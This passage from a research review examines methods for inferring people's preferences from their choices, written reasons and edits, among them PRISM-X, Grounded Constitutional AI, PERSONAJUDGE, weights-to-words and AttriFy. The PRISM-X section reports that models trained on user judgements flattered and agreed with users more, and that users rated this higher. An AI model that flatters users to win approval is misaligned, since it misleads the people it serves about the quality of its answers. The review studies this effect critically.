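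Methods that used readers' survey answers and demographics predicted between 50% and 63% of choices, far below 75.8% but close to the simpler personal model's accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, reached 61.4% from those inputs alone.

Even so, the survey answers may have added little to o4-mini's accuracy. With no information about the readers, o4-mini matched the majority's choice about two thirds of the time. Individual readers usually sided with the majority, so a rough calculation suggests that the same guesses would match around 60% of individual readers' choices. There is no comparison with o4-mini's predictions for the same readers without their survey answers.

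The best method that used the survey scored 63.4% for readers it hadn't seen, but it has a similar problem. It uses the survey answers to adjust weights shared by all readers, so some or all of its success may come from the shared weights rather than the survey answers.

Chung and colleagues offer three explanations for the weak link between readers' survey answers and their choices. The survey questions may have been the wrong ones, 60 readers may be too few, or what people say about their taste may contradict what they choose. The first two are enough to explain the result. Each reader's answers became 93 numbers, and 60 readers are too few for a model to learn reliably how those numbers relate to taste. Many of the questions were also about habits, such as how often someone plays sport. If a reader says she enjoys crime novels, we still can't tell which of two passages on other subjects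 she would prefer.

### PRISM participants two years later

The studies so far predict choices between texts that already existed. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, used participants' earlier judgements to train new models and asked the same people to try them. In September 2025, 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which:

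- an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters
- the same model after further training on all PRISM participants' judgements together
- a personal version, trained on the same judgements but with a learned code for each participant
- a version of Llama with a description of the participant in its instructions, containing either demographics alone or also a summary of their stated preferences and past conversations

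Each participant held conversations with all four models on four topics. The table shows how often participants preferred each model's first answer and how its average rating after the whole conversation compared with the ordinary model's.

| Model | Preferred first answer | Rating out of 100, compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Training on everyone's judgements | 28.5% | +4.33 |
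| Ordinary model | 22.0% | |
| Description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Training on judgements clearly helped, but most of the benefit came from other people's judgements. The personal model beat the one trained on everyone's judgements by 1.46 rating points, which was statistically significant but tiny. For first answers, the difference was just short of significant after correction. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a few conversations reveal little about an individual. It isn't independent support, though, because the personal model was trained on the same PRISM judgements.

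Answer length explains much of the poor result for models given a description of stated preferences. These models wrote the shortest first answers, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary model and 355 for the two trained models. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 1.57. Once the researchers allowed for length, the disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant. They note that they used fairly small models and didn't refine the instructions, so larger models might make better use of the same information.

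The training also strengthened behaviours that few people would ask for. According to a language model's scores of the conversations, the trained models flattered and agreed with users more, and acted more like a friend. Participants rated conversations with more of these behaviours higher, even after the researchers controlled for length. An inverse constitutional method could reasonably infer from such ratings that these people like flattery, which many of them would probably deny.

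Kirk and colleagues also tested whether a language model could stand in for each participant. They gave GPT-4o the person's demographics, values and written wishes for an AI, then showed it the four conversations. It picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The test had no version without the personal details, so it's unclear how much they contributed. Participants' own answers about the same conversations didn't always agree. The model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first in only 68.8% of cases.

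Their stated preferences seemed steadier. In 2023 each participant had written a short description of how an AI should behave. Two years later, 92.0% agreed that their own description still reflected their preferences, though nobody checked how many would also have agreed with another person's description. When the researchers let them edit the text, 46.8% did, changing 121 characters on average, or about a sentence.

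## Studies that ask people for reasons or show them the inferred preferences

The PRISM participants who stood by their descriptions two years later had written those descriptions themselves, whereas confirming an inferred preference means endorsing a language model's words. To involve people in the inference, some studies collect a reason along with each choice, which leaves less for a model to guess. Others show people the inferred preferences and let them accept, reject or change them.

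### Principles built from written reasons

*Beyond Preferences*, by a team at Duke University, extends inverse constitutional AI into Grounded Constitutional AI, which starts from the reasons people give for their preferences. The paper motivates the method with two responses to a nonsense message, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses ask what the user means. The rater preferred the longer one, which repeats the two unknown words and asks about them. The rater's written reason was about tone. The shorter response had asked the user to rephrase the message in English, which the rater found snarky and dismissive. From the choice alone, a language model might instead infer a preference for detail.

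This pair comes from HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which raters justified their choices in writing. The method turns the justifications into principles in four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each justification as one or more general principles, without the details of the conversation.
2. An embedding model converts the principles into numbers, and the method groups those that are similar enough. Unlike k-means, this doesn't require the researchers to fix the number of groups in advance.
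3. A language model summarises the five principles nearest the centre of each group. (The original method instead keeps one principle at random.)
4. An annotator model applies each summary to the recorded choices, and the method ranks the summaries by how well they predict those choices.

The score in the last step is

correct votes / (comparisons to which the principle applies + 9)

Adding 9 to the denominator lowers the scores of principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right in all three of its comparisons scores 3/12, or 0.25. One that is right in 60 of 80 scores 0.67, and one that is right in 120 of 200 scores 0.57. The new formula favours accuracy over breadth in ranking the last two, whereas the original method would rank them equally because both have a net score of 40.

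Five of the final ten principles come from reasons for choices, and the other five come from the short descriptions of ideal AI behaviour that PRISM participants wrote in 2023. A language model splits these descriptions into single principles, and the method groups them so that each sizeable body of opinion is represented. The method then keeps the groups whose principles are most alike. It can't test these principles against choices, because the descriptions don't refer to any particular pair of responses.

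The team added this second source because people choosing between two ordinary answers rarely have reason to think about serious harm. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 justifications and 11.5% of the PRISM descriptions. Words related to tone appeared in 3.6% and 25.5%, respectively. Some of the difference may be due to different people and different instructions.

### Which constitution people liked better

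The team also ran the original inverse constitutional AI method on the HelpSteer2 choices, then showed both constitutions to 51 people from Prolific.

| Question | Grounded constitution | Inverse constitution | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which would you prefer for governing AI in the US? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which is more morally grounded? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
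| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Which could a diverse society more reasonably accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

(For the last three questions, participants rated each constitution separately, and the table shows which one they rated higher.)

The grounded constitution clearly did better, but this doesn't show that written reasons lead to more faithful principles. The participants judged whether they liked the rules. They were not the raters who had made the choices, so they couldn't have known whether the rules described those raters' reasons.

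The two constitutions also differ in content, not only in the use of reasons. The inverse constitution is almost entirely about clear, detailed, relevant and polite answers. The grounded one also has principles about avoiding false or harmful information and acting impartially, which are the kind of concern the PRISM descriptions were meant to add. Of the 102 written answers in which participants explained their preferences, 70 mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, and all 70 favoured the grounded constitution. To find out what the reasons contributed, the team would have to compare the inverse constitution with a version of the grounded one that leaves out the PRISM principles.

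Another 50 people rated principles one at a time, three from each constitution. On a five-point scale, their personal agreement averaged 4.57 for the inverse principles and 4.44 for the grounded ones, not a significant difference. The clearest difference was on fairness, where the inverse principles scored slightly higher. The team concludes that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. People may also agree with almost any single principle, which would leave little room for ratings to differ near the top of the scale, whereas people comparing two lists have to choose one.

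One of the inverse principles was "Provide helpful, relevant information to the user", which nearly anyone would endorse. The team treats its own constitutions as unconfirmed candidates, which it says the people affected should discuss and ratify.

### Do reasons improve predictions?

If a rater's written reasons reflect their preferences, they should help predict the rater's other choices. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained raters, who compared pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each rater made 100 judgements for one or both of these criteria, and could choose "neutral" instead of either response. The raters then watched replays of their sessions and explained their decisions aloud. The researchers gave a language model between one and eight of a rater's judgements as examples and had it predict 60 others.

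| Information about the rater | Accuracy, harmlessness | Accuracy, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgements | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgements and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Judgements and a log of clicks and other actions | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgements, reasons and log | 46.9% | 51.0% |

These are averages over four language models, all from 2024 or 2025, and guessing would give 33.3%. Reasons added 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness over judgements alone. The combination that He and colleagues recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight judgements and their reasons, reached 58.1% and 55.8%. That is ten and six points better than the same model without any information about the rater, but the judgements account for part of the gain.

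Some of what the models learned was specific to the rater. When the researchers replaced a rater's examples with another rater's, accuracy fell by about three points on harmlessness and four on helpfulness. Still, the method did not significantly beat a rule that always predicts the rater's most common label. When a rater disagreed with the majority, the method gave the right label in 36% to 37% of cases. He and colleagues point out that always predicting the majority's choice would score zero there, but random guesses would be right a third of the time.

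The explanations may also be partly invented. A replay doesn't prevent people from rationalising, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and the choice-blindness experiments show how fluently they can do it. Even a rationalisation could improve predictions, because a rater who keeps mentioning tone probably notices it, whether or not it decided the choice she is explaining. Better predictions are therefore evidence that reasons are informative about a person, but not that each reason is true.

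### Showing people an inference after each choice

The raters in these two studies never saw a preference inferred from their own choices. In the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, participants saw such inferences immediately after choosing. The method, which they call weights to words, first needs a set of named dimensions on which people's preferences might differ. It finds these in five steps:

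1. It samples 100 pairs of options, such as films, some very similar and others very different.
2. A language model writes five reasons for choosing each option in a pair.
3. The model merges the reasons into about 50 themes and then into 10 or 15 dimensions, with a name and a description of both ends. For films, one dimension is emotional depth, which runs from "emotionally neutral" to "highly emotional".
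4. The model compares many pairs of options on each dimension, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts these comparisons into a score for each option.
5. A regression finds the direction in the embedding space that best matches the scores for each dimension.

Like the method of Movva and his co-authors, this method finds the dimensions without using human choices, but it names each dimension before finding a direction for it. It can then use these directions to calculate how much any two options differ on each dimension.

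After each choice, the system picks the three dimensions on which the two options differ most, relative to the usual range. It writes a statement about each, such as "You aren't into action intensity". The wording has five levels, which run from "prefer to skip" to "love" for films and from "downplay" to "prioritize" for moral dilemmas. The level depends on how much the chosen option differs from the rejected one.

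The system generalises from a single choice to produce each statement, so many are bound to be wrong. If Maria picks a funny film with little action over a serious one with a lot of it, the system may tell her that she loves humour and would skip action. But she may care about only the humour or only the action, or have picked the film for its lead actor. One group of participants could affirm or remove each statement, and another could change its level, for example from "love" to "aren't into".

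### How the edits enter the model

Each level corresponds to a number. For each dimension, the method averages these numbers over all the times it showed a statement about that dimension, counting a removed statement as zero.

Suppose the five levels are worth −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and Maria sees four statements about humour, two saying "love" and two saying "like". If she affirms them all, the average is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.5. If she removes both "love" statements, they count as 0 and the average is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. If she can re-grade them, she can replace them with the opposite preference, and changing both to "aren't into" makes the average (−1 − 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.

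The method rescales the list of averages for all the dimensions, θ̄, to the same overall size as the weights estimated from the choices alone. The edits can therefore change only the signs and relative sizes of the final values. If Maria's edits halved all of the averages, the rescaling would undo the change.

The final weights θ are those that minimise

−Σ log P(recorded choice) + (λ/2) ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) ‖θ − θ̄‖²

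The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty, with the gap between two options now equal to the weighted sum of their differences on each dimension. The second term keeps the weights small. The third pulls them towards θ̄, the centre of a prior in statistical terms, with a strength set by μ.

Suppose that humour is the only dimension and that Maria has made one choice, picking the film that was funnier by one unit. Ignore the rescaling, set λ to 0 and set μ to 1. If she affirms a statement worth 1, the best weight is about 1.23. If she removes it, θ̄ is 0 and the best weight is about 0.40. For another pair with the same difference in humour, the model would put the probability that she chooses the funnier film at 77% in the first case and 60% in the second. Even after she removes the statement, her earlier choice still counts as some evidence that she likes humour.

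### Two experiments on dilemmas and films

Wojtowicz and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses for two experiments. In one, 450 people read moral dilemmas and chose the more ethical or understandable of two actions. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch right now. Everyone made 20 choices after five practice trials that taught them what the dimensions meant.

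A third of the participants in each experiment saw no statements. For these participants, the model predicted each choice from the person's other 19, to test the dimensions themselves. Predictions from the ten named dimensions were more accurate than predictions from ten random directions in the embedding space, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Restricting the model to sensible explanations evidently improves its predictions, even if nobody checks the explanations.

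For the other participants, Wojtowicz and colleagues compared a model that used the edits with one that used the same dimensions but only the choices. They also showed participants a summary of their preferences from each model and asked which was better.

| Experiment and type of edit | Change in accuracy, tuned settings | Change in accuracy, original settings | Preference for the summary with edits |
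|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, re-grade | +2.3 | +1.1 | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07 |
| Films, re-grade | +2.6 | +0.5 | +1.37 |

The changes in accuracy are in percentage points. The last column shows averages on a six-point scale, where positive numbers favour the summary that used the edits. All four averages are statistically significant. The original settings are the values of λ and μ that the website used during the experiments. The researchers later tuned these settings on four fifths of the participants at a time and tested them on the rest. All the changes in accuracy with tuned settings are significant except the −0.7, whereas only the +1.8 is significant with the original settings.

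The 4.5-point difference is between a model with the whole prior and a model without one, so it doesn't separately measure the benefit of letting people remove wrong inferences. Even if Maria affirmed every statement, θ̄ would contain averages based on her own choices. Such averages can be steadier than weights fitted to 20 choices, and could improve predictions even without her edits. Isolating the effect of the edits would require a control that builds θ̄ as if every participant had affirmed every statement.

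The gain also depends heavily on λ. With λ at 0.01, the researchers tried many other settings, and the largest gain they found for dilemmas from affirming and removing was 2.5 points. The 4.5-point gain came from a search that usually chose a λ of 0.001. Without θ̄, only λ keeps a model from overfitting, so the lower value may have made the comparison model worse as well as making the model with edits better.

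Edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. With the original settings, the models with and without edits became about equally accurate as the number of choices approached 20. A few edits could therefore help an assistant with a new user by standing in for choices the user hasn't made yet.

### Endorsement without better predictions

People who affirmed or removed statements about films clearly preferred the resulting summary, although the model behind it did not predict their choices any better. The experiment was large enough to detect a useful improvement. For the tuned settings, a rough calculation from the reported effect size gives a 95% interval of about −2.1 to +0.7 points for the change in prediction. Participants saw summaries made with the original settings, for which the change was +0.1 points.

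With those settings, edits improved predictions more for dilemmas than for films, but people's preference for the edited summary was about twice as strong for films. So you can't infer how much edits improve accuracy from how strongly people endorse the edited summary, or vice versa. Two such different tasks aren't enough to establish that endorsement and accuracy generally move in opposite directions.

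One likely explanation is that participants were comparing the summary with what they had just told the system. Someone who has removed "You like action intensity" five times will prefer a summary that ranks action lower. The model with edits uses those removals, so a preference for its summary partly confirms that the edits had the intended effect, but is much weaker evidence that they were correct.

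The summary may also describe a person's taste accurately without predicting what she picks on a given evening. Maria might love suspense and still choose a comedy because she is tired. Her edits are similarly ambiguous. She might affirm "You like emotional depth" because it is true of her in general or because it explains the film she has just chosen, and the method records the same answer either way.

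Participants also rated a prediction from each model for a specific pair of films, and thought the predictions that used the edits were more accurate. This complicates the account, because judging a prediction about a particular pair is closer to making a choice than judging a summary is. But each person rated only one prediction per model, the two predictions concerned different pairs, and the system prioritized pairs on which the models disagreed and one of them was confident. These ratings are therefore weaker evidence than the test on all 20 choices.

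Of the studies that infer preferences from choices, these experiments come closest to asking people to confirm the inferred preferences, since people judged statements based on their own choices. But the experiments don't include a comparison with statements based on someone else's choices, like the one in the doctors' bar-chart test, so we can't say how many of the affirmed statements people would have accepted regardless of who made the choices.

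### How well the dimensions fit AI responses

Neither experiment used AI responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues generated 15 dimensions for AI responses, including conciseness, structure, clarity and emotional resonance, but didn't test these with people. The dimensions' fit was worse for AI responses than for any of the other three kinds of option.

| Options | Number of dimensions | Variation captured | Share of the maximum possible | Independence |
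|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15.1% | 57.8% | 0.88 |
| Films | 10 | 14.6% | 46.8% | 0.84 |
| Wines | 15 | 17.2% | 53.0% | 0.90 |
| AI responses | 15 | 6.2% | 14.4% | 0.54 |

"Variation" here means differences between the embeddings of two randomly chosen options. The maximum is the most variation the same number of dimensions could capture if the researchers chose them only for that purpose and didn't need to name them. A dimension's independence is 1 when it doesn't overlap with the others and approaches 0 when the others make it redundant.

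The figures for variation are low partly because two random AI responses usually answer different questions. Much of the difference between them is therefore in subject matter, which a dimension like conciseness isn't supposed to capture. The dimensions might capture more of the difference when a rater compares two answers to the same question.

The overlap between dimensions is more worrying. The list for AI responses includes conciseness, efficiency and depth, and short answers often score high on the first two and low on the third. If Maria removes a statement that she values conciseness but leaves one about efficiency, the model may still predict that she prefers short answers, so her rejection would change little. She might also affirm several statements that amount to a single preference.

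### Choosing from suggested reasons

Seeing a suggested explanation may influence the one people give for their reaction to a film or an AI response. In *ConstitutionMaker*, Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) collected data on this while testing a tool for customising chatbots. At each turn of a conversation, the user sees three possible responses and can praise, criticise or rewrite any of them. For praise and criticism, a language model suggests three reasons, and the user selects one or writes another. The model then turns the reason into a principle, which the user can edit, and the tool adds it to the chatbot's instructions.

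One participant told a travel chatbot about a week-long trip to Japan and immediately received a full itinerary. She complained that it didn't take the user's interests into account. The tool turned her complaint into the principle that when a user mentions a location, the chatbot should ask about their interests before providing an itinerary. Unlike many principles from inverse constitutional AI, this one specifies when it applies.

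The 14 participants were professionals at a large technology company who had all written prompts before. Each spent 20 minutes with the full tool and 20 with a simpler version, which showed one response at a time and gave no help with writing principles. They found it easier to turn feedback into principles with the full tool (5.9 out of 7, compared with 3.9), and 12 of the 14 preferred it. They also wrote more principles with it, 6.8 per chatbot compared with 4.4.

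Of the 95 principles from the full tool, 68 began with praise or criticism:

| Type of feedback | Selected a suggested reason | Wrote their own reason |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 37 | 3 |
| Criticism | 8 | 20 |

Participants mostly used their own words to say what was wrong with a response, but almost always accepted a suggestion about what was right with it. They may have had a clearer idea of what bothered them, or thought that praise wasn't worth the typing. Both explanations are a problem for anyone asking users to confirm why they chose a response, because an inferred preference usually explains what was good about the chosen response. These participants rarely wrote their own explanation of that when the tool offered one.

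One participant disliked an answer about pizzerias but couldn't say why. He said that the suggestions gave him "at least one of many potential reasons" for his reaction. Petridis and colleagues interpret this to mean that the suggestions helped him put an intuition into words, and they may well be right. But he may instead have adopted a plausible reason that had played no part in his reaction. Researchers could find out by checking whether the reasons people select predict how they respond to later answers. The study measured participants' opinions of the tool and how they used it, but not their later choices.

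The design of the tool also affected which preferences people expressed. With the simpler version, they mainly wrote rules to correct mistakes, since they saw no reason to write one when a response was acceptable. With three responses to compare, they more often picked their favourite and praised it. The same person could therefore write quite different constitutions with the two versions. Participants were also acting as designers writing rules for future users, so their principles may not describe what they themselves want.

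### Accepting a definition

A principle such as "select the response with a clear argument" leaves open what counts as clear. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people have to settle such questions in *Let Me Clarify*, using qualities they look for in student essays. In a preliminary study with 62 people, descriptions that seemed more open to interpretation received more distinct interpretations, with a correlation of 0.73.

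When a user describes a quality to measure in essays, the AttriFy system estimates how open to interpretation the description is by having a language model generate ten interpretations and measuring how much they differ. If they differ a lot, it asks the user for clarification. Otherwise it writes a short program to measure the quality in every essay. The user reads an explanation of what the program does, then accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. For example, a teacher might want essays to "take a clear stance", and AttriFy might propose looking for a sentence resembling a thesis in the first paragraph. Once the user accepts a program, a table shows its results for each essay.

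In the main study, 32 participants used both AttriFy and an ordinary chat interface that wrote a program at every step, however vague the description. Participants accepted 91% of the ordinary interface's programs and 88% of AttriFy's. Holter and colleagues had expected the ordinary interface to have the lower acceptance rate because its programs relied on more guesswork.

The researchers then ran the programs on 200 essays. Most of the programs (63%) relied on fixed lists of words, and another 26% relied on surface statistics. Of all the programs, 38% returned zero for more than half of the essays. A zero can be correct, because some qualities are rare. But a list of words is a crude measure of a quality like originality, and a program that gives most essays the same score does little to distinguish them.

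When a user's answer was vague, 40% of AttriFy's programs returned mostly zeros, compared with 26% when the answer was more specific. Clarification could therefore help, but asking more questions didn't reliably provide it. As the conversation continued, the estimated number of interpretations rose almost as often as it fell. One participant explained strong reasoning in terms of empirical evidence, then credible sources, then how well the essay combined the findings, so each answer clarified what the participant meant but also added more to interpret.

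Holter and colleagues also found, in a preliminary inspection, that some accepted programs did not match the preferences participants had stated. They haven't established how common this was, or whether participants noticed the mismatches and accepted the programs anyway. Participants may have judged that a program dealt with the right subject without checking whether it measured what they meant. Half of them answered "not applicable" to a question about correcting mismatches, which suggests they hadn't noticed any.

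AttriFy's users were defining qualities of essays rather than judging AI responses, and the system doesn't infer preferences from choices. But they had more information than someone asked to confirm a one-line principle, because they could read how each program worked and inspect its results. They accepted both the wording of a description and how it was applied, but even that didn't guarantee that it matched what they had said they wanted. Holter and colleagues plan to have independent readers compare the stated preferences with the programs, at first without knowing which programs the participants had accepted.
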